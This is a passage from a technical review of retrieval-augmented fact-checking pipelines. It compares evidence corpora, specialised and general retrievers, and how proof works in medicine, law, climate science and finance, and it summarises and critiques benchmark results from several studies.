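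Their examples explain the pattern better than the scores do. For the false claim that ginkgo relieves tinnitus, PubMed supplied a 1998 paper describing ginkgo as a treatment, and the verdict was "supported". Wikipedia supplied a sentence saying that systematic reviews had found no evidence of a benefit. A PubMed search can return any paper on a subject, including outliers, while an encyclopedia article often cites a review that has already weighed those papers. The phrase "systematic review" appeared 89 times in the evidence retrieved from Wikipedia for the 327 HealthFC claims. HealthFC's verdicts also rest largely on such reviews, which gives Wikipedia a further advantage on this dataset.

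In the vitamin C case, the pipeline retrieved an excellent source but selected the wrong sentence from it, although Vladika and Matthes count this as another case in which a standalone study misled the pipeline. The PubMed sentence that led to the verdict "supported" came from a 2013 paper by Hemilä and Chalker, and was about how long colds last and how severe they are. *Vitamin C and Infections* confirms that this paper is the same Cochrane review that Wikipedia cited. Wikipedia helped because its editors had already picked out the review's finding that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in the general community. A bank that bought the most authoritative rulebook on the market could still get wrong verdicts in this way.

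Wikipedia also failed on some claims. For the false claim that macrolides, a class of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks, it supplied a description of their chemical structure, and the verifier labelled the claim "supported". PubMed supplied a review that had found an increased risk.

Vladika and Matthes explain that Google's scores on the two technical datasets, SciFact and PubMedQA, are inflated. Google matched the gold evidence on SciFact and beat it on PubMedQA, but the claims in both datasets come from sentences in published abstracts, and Google is powerful enough to find the original sentence. Its snippets also tend to contain a website's verdict on a claim instead of the evidence for that verdict. On HealthFC and CoVERT, whose claims come from members of the public, Google did worse than Wikipedia. PubMed also contains the source abstracts, so its SciFact score is probably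 somewhat inflated too. A firm that tests its system on claims written from its own documents will make the same error, because it will learn only how well the system finds a sentence that is certain to be there.

### Authority and closeness

In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a builder should simply collect the most authoritative documents available, as the ginkgo example might suggest. They collected 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained a single factual error, and asked models to identify the texts with errors and locate each error. The models worked without documents, with journal articles and clinical guidelines, or with texts from the same encyclopedia and consultation pages as the test items.

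| F1 for locating errors | No documents | Authoritative sources | Same sources as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, a general model | 60.5 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| XiaoYi, a medical model | 67.6 | 68.3 | 70.5 |

With the authoritative sources, both models raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer real errors than with no documents. DeepSeek-R1 found 71 per cent of the errors, down from 76. He and colleagues attribute this to poor matches between the texts and the references, because a loosely related passage can make a model more likely to accept a statement that the passage doesn't confirm.

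The closer texts did better partly because of how the test was designed. They came from the same pool of 6,405 texts as the test items, which the team had paraphrased, so a model may often have retrieved something close to the original of the text it was checking. Someone building a fact-checking system can't count on such a close match, so the modest results with journals and guidelines are more realistic. Those results suggest that authoritative sources help little unless the passages address the claim.

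Other medical experiments also show that a poorly matched corpus can be worse than none. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), three ways of retrieving passages from medical textbooks all lowered a model's score on difficult questions that the textbooks covered poorly. With a better-matched corpus and a different set of exam questions, selective retrieval raised the score. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged only 22 per cent of a conventional medical system's top 16 passages relevant, and found no relevant passage for 31 per cent of queries. In fact-checking, Usmanova and colleagues found that retrieved evidence sometimes led to worse verdicts than the claim alone, and that accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher with gold evidence than with retrieved evidence.

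Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the choice of corpus matters little. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, they tested five general models on ten sets of medical questions with four corpora: PubMed, medical textbooks, an archive of patients' questions to doctors, and Yahoo Answers, where anyone could answer. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of corpus. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.4 per cent with no documents, 86.9 with PubMed and 86.5 with Yahoo Answers. They conclude that the models make poor use of the evidence they are given.

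These models also knew much of the medicine already, which leaves little for any corpus to add. PubMed did clearly improve the answers to questions that experts had written from PubMed papers, and this exception supports that explanation. A general model is unlikely to have memorised a bank's internal policies or last month's tax guidance, so the corpus should matter more for questions about them.

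### From traffic stops to allergies

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more direct test of moving a pipeline between professions. It describes an assistant that runs on a local computer, listens to a conversation and checks what people say about the law during a traffic stop. The team then gave the assistant a medical corpus and used it on claims about allergies, such as that people allergic to eggs can't have a flu vaccine.

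The legal corpus has 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes and 22 summaries of federal court rulings. The medical corpus has 280 passages from American public health agencies and drug labels. A claim detector filters the speech, the retriever finds the five closest rules, and the verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from 2024.

The verifier is more constrained than usual. It restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of the retrieved rules, quotes the deciding words and marks whether that rule matches the restated claim. Ordinary code turns that answer into a verdict. If the verifier picks no rule, the verdict is "not covered", the system's version of NEI. When Forcha and colleagues had the verifier give a verdict directly, its accuracy on legal claims was about the same, but it made 13 serious errors (calling a true claim false or a false claim true) instead of 5.

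| Accuracy (serious errors) | Traffic law, 141 claims | Allergies, 148 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% (5) | 87.8% (5) |
| No retrieval, same model | 59.6% (20) | 56.1% (20) |
| Passages of 75 words only | 75.9% (15) | 87.8% (5) |
| Correct passage always included | 85.8% (7) | 89.2% (5) |

Forcha and colleagues reworded the prompt in medical terms but didn't otherwise retune the verifier, which worked at least as well in medicine as in the first field. The corpus was essential in both fields. Without it, the model often rejected true but recent medical advice, including a 2023 change to the guidance on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies.

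Changing the corpus was not enough for the claim detector, which recognised 96 per cent of new legal claims but only 57 per cent of the allergy claims. The detector is two small classifiers trained mostly on made-up traffic-stop conversation. The 87.8 per cent must therefore describe claims that went straight to the retriever and verifier, since the old detector would have blocked more than four in ten of them. Replacing the detector with a similarity threshold let through 146 of the 148 claims, but also 10 of 25 remarks from a doctor's visit that contained no claim. Forcha and colleagues conclude that only the detector needs to be rebuilt for each field. It was also the only component they had trained on examples from the first field, so the experiment is better evidence that a general model can work with a new corpus than that a verifier trained for one field can work in another.

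Changing the corpus can also require changing how much surrounding text the verifier sees. The system normally shows the verifier a legal subsection together with the rest of its section, up to 220 words. When Forcha and colleagues showed only the 75-word passage that the retriever had matched, serious errors on legal claims tripled. A subsection of a statute often depends on a definition or an exception elsewhere in the section, and without it the rule can appear to mean something different. Short passages did no harm on allergy claims, probably because each paragraph of a medical guideline makes sense by itself.

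The legal documents needed other preparation, which required some knowledge of statutes to devise. Restricting each search to federal law and the law of the relevant state raised the share of development claims with a correct section in the top five from 79 to 93 per cent, and adding section headings to the passages added about nine points.

Better documents wouldn't have removed the remaining errors. When Forcha and colleagues made sure the correct legal rule was always among the five, accuracy rose by almost six points, but the number of serious errors didn't fall. In one case, the verifier accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. In another, it relied on a Supreme Court ruling that holds the opposite of the claim.

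These results come from easy conditions. The system's developers wrote the test claims themselves and checked them against the corpus, so the claims are cleaner than real speech and most have an answer in the documents. No clinician has yet reviewed the allergy labels. A collection of 280 passages on one subject is far easier to search than PubMed. With about 140 claims in each field, the difference between 80 and 88 per cent is weak evidence of which field is harder.

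It also matters which field a system is built for first. Forcha and colleagues moved from law to medicine and kept showing whole sections, which medicine didn't need. A builder who started with medical guidelines would have found 75-word passages adequate. Keeping that setting for traffic law would have produced 15 serious errors instead of 5, and the builder could not have predicted this from the medical results.

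## How vocabulary affects the search for evidence

A retriever can miss the passage that settles a claim when the two use different words. Medicine has better tools for this problem than law, finance or climate science. But specialised vocabulary is not a strong reason to train a specialised retriever, because medically trained retrievers work reasonably well on other subjects, and in both medicine and law specialised retrievers often do no better than good general ones. The larger difficulty seems to be the gap between the everyday language of claims and the technical language of documents, which exists in every field.

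### How wording hides a passage

Synonyms are the simplest case. Usmanova and colleagues give the example of a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth. The supporting abstract uses "suppresses", so the verb added nothing to the abstract's score, and keyword search missed the deciding sentence. The drug's name will often bring up the abstract anyway, but a claim with few distinctive words has no such term to match.

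Abbreviations cause false matches as well as misses. In a cardiologist's notes, "MI" usually means myocardial infarction, a heart attack, but it can also mean mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. A keyword search for "heart attack" misses notes that use only the abbreviation, while a search for "MI" also returns notes about leaking valves.

A claim in lay language can share no words with the evidence for it. Usmanova and colleagues paraphrase a social media post as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The post shared no words with the scientific abstract that supports it, and the retriever returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature. Everyday accounts of Supreme Court rulings differ from the court's own language in the same way.

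Words can also match while their meanings differ. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The medical retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small Llama model used them in its answer. In *FinMTEB*, a set of tests for financial text, Tang and Yang (2025) point out that "liability" has negative overtones of debt and risk in finance but is a neutral term for legal responsibility elsewhere. A retriever trained mostly on the legal sense might rank a negligence case above a balance sheet.

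Dense retrieval handles synonyms better, but only if its model has learned the terms. A tokenizer splits text into pieces before a model processes it. *MedEIR* (2025), which presents a medical retrieval model, says that general tokenizers often handle medical vocabulary poorly. An unfamiliar drug name may reach a model as several fragments that mean nothing by themselves.

### What a controlled vocabulary can do

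UMLS gives each medical concept one identifier and groups under it the names that many separate vocabularies use. A search program can look up "heart attack", find "myocardial infarction" under the same identifier and search for both. Developers can also build this knowledge into an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for dense retrieval. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues, 2025) mentions one called BioLORD, which learned from UMLS and set a new best result at matching terms to medical concepts. A vocabulary doesn't show which meaning of "MI" a writer intended, though, and it probably helps more with the names of drugs and diseases than with verbs such as "suppress".

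Law has partial equivalents. In Singapore, law reporters attach catchwords to each judgment. According to *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025), these name the central concepts of a case even where the judgment never mentions them, much as a subject heading does for a medical paper. Irish and British statutes have long titles that summarise their scope, and the European Union indexes its documents with a multilingual thesaurus, EuroVoc. But both legal concepts and the words for them vary between countries, so catchwords written for Singapore would be of limited use in Ireland.

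In finance, companies listed in the United States label the figures in their accounts with standard tags, so a program can find net income whatever the company calls it. The tags are less help with prose. Finance also has dictionaries, and Tang and Yang built one of their search tests from a glossary published by Goldman Sachs. In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes glossaries with its reports, but these define technical terms for the reports' readers, so they are unlikely to connect a hashtag with the research on ice loss.

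Where there is no suitable vocabulary, a language model can translate the query. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite exam questions in the language of textbooks. One question describes a seven-year-old boy whose asthma gets worse in spring when he plays in the garden, and asks which chemical messenger is involved. The model turned it into "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". Across matched tests, rewriting raised accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 12 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions.

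The rewritten query translates the wording but also adds the model's own guess at the answer, since IL-4 is a chemical messenger. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* describes a similar step that went wrong. A model mistook a child's illness for a parvovirus infection, and the search based on that guess found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. This problem matters particularly for a fact-checker, because it needs evidence against a claim as well as for it. Sultana and colleagues reduced the risk by also searching with the original wording.

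### Nine systems on four sets of claims

Usmanova and colleagues ran the broadest test of how well whole pipelines work on different kinds of claim and evidence. They used SciFact, Climate-FEVER and two datasets with less formal claims, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck. AVeriTeC has 5,783 claims from fact-checking sites, with evidence from the open web. ClimateCheck has about 3,200 claims from social media, with a corpus of 394,269 scientific abstracts.

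The nine systems were random guessing, two simple classifiers based on word counts, two small fine-tuned models, two sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024) and two complete pipelines. The pipelines, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, came first and second in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, and both use dense retrieval. Usmanova and colleagues scored search separately from verdicts. For keyword search they used BM25 and the older TF-IDF, both of which give more weight to rare words.

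The table shows the share of the gold evidence that each method found in its first 5 and first 20 results.

| First 5 / first 20 results | TF-IDF | Sanctuary | AIC CTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.22 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| AVeriTeC (open web) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.08 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.35 |

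With five results, the dense systems easily beat keyword search on SciFact, but keyword search came first on the open-web claims. Usmanova and colleagues explain that searching by meaning works well on scientific abstracts, while open-web claims and their evidence tend to share ordinary words. But with 20 results, keyword search came first on SciFact and Sanctuary came first on the open-web claims. The number of documents retrieved therefore affects which search method a builder should prefer, and the results for passing 20 documents to a re-ranker point the opposite way from those for passing five straight to the verifier.

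The keyword scores on SciFact also look too low. TF-IDF found 81 per cent of the evidence in its first 20 results but only about a quarter of that in the first five, roughly what random ordering of the 20 would give. BM25 did just as badly. It scored 0.21 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten. Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, measured BM25 at 0.69 on SciFact. A faulty baseline may therefore explain much of the dense systems' lead.

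The open-web result may be biased towards keyword search, because the test counts a document as found if it shares enough words with questions and answers that annotators wrote. TF-IDF's score is also the same for 5 and 20 results, which is odd, because the longer list should include at least a few more matching documents.

On ClimateCheck, no method found more than 12 per cent of the evidence in its first five results. Usmanova and colleagues link this to how few words the claims share with their evidence. For each claim, they divided the number of different words it shares with its gold evidence by the number of different words in the two together. The average was 0.087 on SciFact and 0.047 on ClimateCheck. For example, a claim of 12 different words that shares ten of them with an abstract of 110 different words scores 10/112, or 0.09. If it shares five, it scores 5/117, or 0.04.

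This is good evidence that ClimateCheck's claims are worded less like their documents, but it doesn't show how much of the search failure that difference caused. ClimateCheck's corpus is also 76 times the size of SciFact's, which makes any search harder. Search results were poor even on Climate-FEVER, which had the highest overlap, at 0.122. That overlap is partly due to Climate-FEVER's short evidence passages, since a longer passage contains more words that aren't in the claim.

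### From search results to verdicts

The next table gives macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for the verdicts. Longformer, a small model, was trained on each dataset's own claims without any evidence.

| | Evidence | SciFact | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 33 | 23 | 33 | 22 |
| Longformer | None | 44 | 38 | 61 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 39 | 43 | 45 | 17 |
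| Llama 3.1 70B | BM25 | 45 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| AIC CTU | Own search | 48 | 37 | 29 | 34 |
| Sanctuary | Own search | 70 | 48 | 31 | 39 |

Sanctuary, the pipeline mentioned earlier, scored 70 on SciFact but 31 on ClimateCheck, which is about the level of random guessing. Its developers built it for open-web claims and didn't tune it on medicine, so the drop isn't evidence that a medical pipeline fails on climate claims.

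The size of the fall is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by label gives Sanctuary F1 scores on ClimateCheck of 71 for supported claims, 45 for refuted claims and 37 for NEI, which average 51, not 31. Even at 51, Sanctuary would have done worse than Longformer, which was given no evidence. Longformer had trained on ClimateCheck's claims and had presumably learned how the false ones are worded, so a high score on this dataset needn't reflect any ability to check facts.

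Finding more evidence didn't always lead to better verdicts. In the first five results, AIC CTU found more of SciFact's evidence than Sanctuary did, but its macro-F1 was 22 points lower. Most of the gap came from claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI), where AIC CTU's F1 was 18 and Sanctuary's was 67.

Models could do worse with poor evidence than with none. On ClimateCheck, adding documents found by BM25 lowered the accuracy of the smaller Llama from 53 to 28 per cent and that of the larger one from 54 to 35, losses of 24 and 19 points. For the larger model, the breakdown by label is again inconsistent with these figures and would imply a gain in macro-F1. On the open-web claims, retrieved evidence raised accuracy by 22 and 7 points.

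The gain of 14 to 22 points from gold evidence suggests that retrieval is the main bottleneck for most of the datasets, but the ClimateCheck figures point to a second problem. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence there added 14 and 15 points, less than retrieved evidence had taken away, so both Llama models apparently did worse with the right documents than with none. They may not have recognised that a casual post and a formal abstract concerned the same finding. In the error analysis, the two competition systems often labelled informal paraphrases of scientific findings NEI, apparently for this reason.

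Some of the gain from gold evidence may also be artificial. NEI claims may have no gold evidence, in which case a model could again identify them by their empty evidence field.

Poor search results affected a much stronger verifier just as badly. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, 63 open-web claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims.

| Accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
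|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81% | 69% |
| With TF-IDF evidence | 38% | 60% |
| With TF-IDF evidence and a second search if needed | 48% | 56% |
| With gold evidence | 87% | 71% |

The model's training data probably included many of the open-web claims, since fact-checking sites had published verdicts on them. For claims about a bank's internal rules, the 49-point gap between TF-IDF evidence and gold evidence is more relevant, though the sample is small. Letting the model search again closed only a fifth of that gap.

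The labels are somewhat unreliable. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 40 of the systems' errors and agreed on 72 per cent of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Both attributed 38 per cent of the errors to wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore advise ignoring differences below about five points, but the gains from gold evidence are well above that.

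### Search also fails in its home field

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* describes a test of a medical retriever with medical documents, a combination that might be expected to avoid most of these failures. Eighteen medical experts examined the passages that MedCPT, the retriever trained on PubMed's search logs, returned for 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They counted a passage as relevant only if it contained a fact that a good answer must include, so a passage on the right subject could still fail.

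The low overall figures given earlier hide a surprising difference between the two kinds of question.

| Top 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 28% | 16% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Essential facts covered | 54% | 28% |

Vocabulary is probably not the main obstacle, because patients' plain questions did no worse than exam questions, which use proper medical terms. An exam question describes a case, and the passage that answers it may be about a disease the question doesn't mention. Finding that passage requires identifying the disease as well as matching the wording. A lawyer looking for the rule that governs a set of facts has much the same problem.

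When the search results lacked the evidence for an essential fact, Llama 3.1 8B included that fact 39 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when it answered without searching. The retrieved passages seem to have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

The researchers then rewrote the queries and added a filter trained on the experts' judgements. On 27 published clinical cases, the share of the top eight passages that were relevant rose from 42 to 54 per cent, but the number of cases with no relevant passage also rose, from five to six. Replacing MedCPT with a small general embedding model gave no consistent improvement, so the medical retriever wasn't obviously the problem.

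### Specialised retrievers at home and away

Other comparisons within medicine show little advantage for specialised models. Khodadad and colleagues report that many medical embedding models perform worse than strong general ones. Their own model, which they trained on two million pairs of medical texts, beat both kinds. But its training and test data came from many of the same sources, so its lead may be smaller on a hospital's own documents.

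Sultana and colleagues compared MedEmbed, a medical embedding model, with BGE, a general one. They report that MedEmbed scored 0.1 points higher on average across four set-ups that used a medical language model and rewritten queries. BGE did better in all twelve of the other matched pairs in their full results that used dense retrieval. With Gemma 3, a general language model, BGE led by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

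Khattab and colleagues tested BMRetriever, a medically trained retriever with two billion parameters, outside medicine. The table shows nDCG@10 for BMRetriever, BM25 and three general models.

| | Seven medical tasks | Five other tasks | Finance questions (one of the five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| BMRetriever | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| E5 Large V2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| LLM2Vec | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
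| Promptriever | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

On the finance questions, BMRetriever did clearly better than keyword search but worse than these general models, which also roughly matched or beat it on medicine, so a bank would have little reason to choose it. Most of its shortfall outside medicine comes from one task, finding the best counterargument to an argument. Without that task, its average is 0.61, about the same as theirs. But that task could matter in fact-checking, where the most valuable passage is often one that disagrees with the claim.

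BMRetriever's training included some general material, so its results don't isolate the effect of medical training. Khattab and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they trained retrievers on either medical or general examples. Each example had a query, a passage that answers it and a near miss. Training raises the similarity between the query and the right passage relative to the others, by minimising

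loss = −log(e^s(right) / sum of e^s over all the passages compared)

where s is the similarity between a passage and the query. Suppose there are only two passages. If the right one has a similarity of 0.8 and the near miss 0.7, the fraction is 0.52. Pushing the near miss down to 0.2 raises the fraction to 0.65 and so lowers the loss.

The experiment used two medical and two general training sets with four base models. On the five non-medical tasks, the better medical set beat the better general set by three to six points for every base model. Each result comes from a single training run, and the medical sets included varied material such as online questions and conversations with doctors. Still, the results suggest that a retriever can learn from medical examples to distinguish an answer from text that merely resembles one, and can then do the same in other subjects.

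The case for specialised models looks stronger in finance. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) found that seven leading general models did worse on financial text than on general text, even after allowing for its greater complexity. Tang and Yang later compared 15 models, and those adapted to finance consistently did better than the general ones. These tests cover more of finance than the questions Khattab and colleagues used, which Tang and Yang describe as mainly opinions from online platforms. But one of the adapted models was Tang and Yang's own, and many of the tests involve sorting or comparing texts instead of searching.

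Simple word counting beat every dense model in one of those other tasks, judging how similar two financial texts are. This may be partly because annual reports repeat the same legal disclaimers, and a dense model may rate two reports as similar when they share a disclaimer but contain different news. A bank should therefore keep keyword search for comparison even if it buys a financial model.

In law, the company Isaacus published both a benchmark and the model that came first on it, Kanon 2 Embedder. This legal model scored 86.0, against 85.7 for Voyage 3 Large, a broader commercial model. Butler and colleagues conclude that legal training is associated with better results, partly because they count the Voyage models as adapted to law too. But Voyage Law 2, an older model built specifically for legal search, scored 79.6, below the 83.0 of Qwen3 Embedding 8B, a general model. The top model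 on a well-known general benchmark came only seventh on the legal one, so general rankings were no substitute for a legal test.

Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), who had no model of their own to promote, compared legal and general models in *UK-PRBENCH*. They took paragraphs from British judgments that cite an earlier case, removed the citation, and tested whether each model could find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates. The best legal model and a general model of the same size both ranked the right paragraph first 40 per cent of the time. The legal model placed it in the top 50 results 81 per cent of the time, and the general model 80 per cent.

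Training on the task itself changed scores much more, but not always for the better. Nomic, a small general model, rose from 29 to 54 per cent after training on about 15,000 citations, the best result for single paragraphs. Another general model fell from 36 to 3 per cent. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same settings for every model, so the large drops probably reflect unsuitable settings more than anything about law. After the same training, ordinary BERT scored 42 per cent and Legal-BERT, a version pretrained on legal texts, scored 30.

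Citations could thus be used to train a legal retriever, as PubMed's search logs were for MedCPT, without lawyers having to label anything. They are imperfect training data, since a judge may leave a relevant paragraph uncited. The length of the passages searched also matters. Before training, every model was worse at ranking the right text first when Premasiri and Ranasinghe added the neighbouring paragraphs. But a verifier may need those paragraphs to interpret a rule, as the traffic-law experiment showed. A builder can therefore search single paragraphs and then pass the surrounding text to the verifier.

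## What counts as proof in medicine, law, climate science and finance

A verifier labels a claim "supported" when a passage agrees with it, but that agreement is stronger proof in some fields than in others. In medicine, it also matters how good the study was and what other studies found. In law, it matters which court gave the ruling and whether a later court has overruled it. In finance, an accurate figure from a company's accounts may be for the wrong year. Builders can put many of these rules into metadata and code. This works best in finance, because companies file many of their figures in machine-readable form. It works less well in law and medicine, where the hard part is often deciding how a rule applies.

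### One verdict, right in medicine and wrong in law

Suppose a pipeline receives the claim that people with an egg allergy can have any flu vaccine suitable for their age. The retriever finds American public-health guidance that has included this advice since 2023, and the verifier correctly labels the claim "supported". The next claim is that a state's restriction on abortion is unconstitutional if it places an undue burden on the woman. The retriever finds Planned Parenthood v. Casey, the 1992 Supreme Court ruling that set out this test in nearly the same words. The verifier labels this claim "supported" too, which is wrong because the court overruled Casey in 2022.

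The verifier read both passages correctly. But a health agency that changes its advice normally replaces the old page, so a recently copied corpus contains the current version. Courts don't rewrite old opinions, so the text of Casey is the same as it was in 1992, and the overruling appears only in a separate document written thirty years later. The claim's date matters too, because the undue-burden test did apply in 2000. A legal verifier therefore needs the date for which a claim is meant to hold, and neither FEVER nor SciFact attaches one to its claims.

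| | What settles a claim | What outranks what | When a source stops counting | What "not enough information" (NEI) can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All the sound studies on the question | A good systematic review over a single trial | A journal retracts it, or better studies contradict it | Nobody has studied the question, or the studies are too weak |
| Law | A statute or ruling that binds the court concerned | A higher court over a lower one | A later court overrules it, or a legislature changes the law | The source is silent or doesn't apply, or courts disagree |
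| Climate science | An assessment of the whole literature | An assessment report over a single paper | A newer assessment revises it | Evidence is scarce or conflicting |
| Finance | A filing, for the right company, period and unit | A corrected filing over the original | The company restates its figures | The company didn't report the figure, or the search missed it |

### Medicine: one abstract is rarely enough

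Medical researchers rank evidence partly by how a study was done. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. An observational study follows people treated as part of their normal care, so sicker patients may have received a different drug from healthier ones.

GRADE is a widely used system for rating the certainty of the combined evidence in a systematic review. Evidence starts with a high rating if it comes from randomised trials and a low one if it comes from observational studies. *Acute and chronic effects of stretching on balance*, a systematic review, lists five reasons for lowering a rating: flaws in the studies, unexplained differences between their results, evidence about the wrong patients or outcomes, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Reviewers may raise a rating if, for example,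 the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

*Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs* defines each rating, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the wording that goes with it.

| Certainty | The true effect compared with the estimate | How a review words the finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lies close to it | The treatment reduces the risk |
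| Moderate | Is probably close, but could differ substantially | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
| Low | May differ substantially | The treatment may reduce the risk |
| Very low | Probably differs substantially | The effects are very uncertain |

A verifier that compares one claim with one abstract can't apply this system. If the claim is that a drug prevents falls and the abstract reports that it prevented falls, the verdict is "supported" whether the trial had 40 patients or 4,000. A single abstract can't show two of the five reasons for lowering a rating, differences between studies and missing studies. Flaws in a study may be visible only in its methods section, and the abstract may omit results too. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, report that 61 per cent of the clinically relevant claims in a database of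 cancer mutations rest on experimental results or tables that the papers' abstracts leave out.

SciFact's labels have the same limit, so a high score on SciFact shows that a verifier can interpret a finding, but a builder still has to decide how much weight to give it. The builder could partly address this by searching systematic reviews and showing their ratings of the evidence with the verdict. The verifier would then also have to distinguish "reduces" from "may reduce", which a lenient one could easily treat as the same.

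A language model is unlikely to supply the missing rating from memory. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. The models saw only the claims, and about 96 per cent of the graded claims came from single trials that a program had ranked by risk of bias. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would read a GRADE rating it was given. It does show that a builder shouldn't trust a small open model's own judgement of how strong the evidence is.

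The same work shows how easily grades from different systems get mixed up. The United States Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, gives a service grade D when it is at least moderately certain that the service does no good on balance, and grade I when the evidence is insufficient. Tayebi Arasteh placed both grades in the lowest level of evidence strength, though he gave them different truth labels. For a fact-checker, grade D refutes a claim that the service is worthwhile, while grade I means NEI.

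Medical sources can become unreliable in two ways. A journal may retract a paper, as The Lancet did in 2010 with a 1998 paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. PubMed marks such papers as retracted, but their abstracts remain readable, and a corpus copied before the retraction lacks the mark. More often, a better study contradicts an older paper that has no other fault. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 treatments and practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Journals don't retract the earlier studies in such cases, so a filter for retracted papers would leave them in the corpus.

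Experts also disagree about when to label a claim "not enough information" (NEI). Reisle and colleagues' annotators gave the same label 78 per cent of the time, and in 88 per cent of their disagreements one of the labels was NEI. Some annotators accepted details that a reader could reasonably infer from the passage, while others wanted the passage to state them.

### Law: which rulings count, and for how long

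In countries such as the United States and England, a higher court's rulings are binding, meaning that lower courts in the same system must follow them. Rulings from other systems are only persuasive, so a Florida state court may follow a Texas decision or ignore it. The majority's reasoning in a case can bind later courts, but a dissent can't, even if it contains a sentence that matches the claim being checked word for word.

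CaseFacts, a dataset by Putta and colleagues, deals with one part of this, rulings that were later overruled. A language model wrote its 6,294 claims from expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases, and 500 of the claims are labelled "overruled". An ordinary inference model proved unusable for finding these, so Putta and colleagues turned to a large model, but there were too many pairs of claims for it to check them all. They took samples and found that contradictory claims tend to be similar, with 95 per cent of the contradictions having a cosine similarity between about 0.70 and 0.95. The large model then checked the 199,203 pairs in that range and found 1,946 contradictions, which the researchers examined for overrulings.

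Contradictory claims can score as similar in a search by meaning, so a legal retriever may return both an old ruling and the one that replaced it. The scores won't show which is still law.

The "overruled" labels are less reliable than the others. Putta and colleagues confirmed an overruling by checking that the later case had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". Those terms describe what the Supreme Court did with the lower court's judgment in the same case, not whether it overruled an older precedent. Human annotators then reviewed the candidates for the test set and kept 44 of the 59 claims labelled "overruled", compared with about nine in ten of the rest. The training set had no such review.

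On the 500 test claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 60.0 per cent of the time from memory and 57.4 per cent with open web search. The difference is 13 claims and may be due to chance. A program that always answered "supported" would be right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also had to name the cases behind each verdict, and scored only 0.23 out of 1 without search and 0.21 with it. Search did worse partly because it turned up cases outside the fixed list of 3,299, which the scoring counted as misses. The experiment shows that GPT-4o was bad at this task, but it is weak evidence that web search makes legal fact-checking worse.

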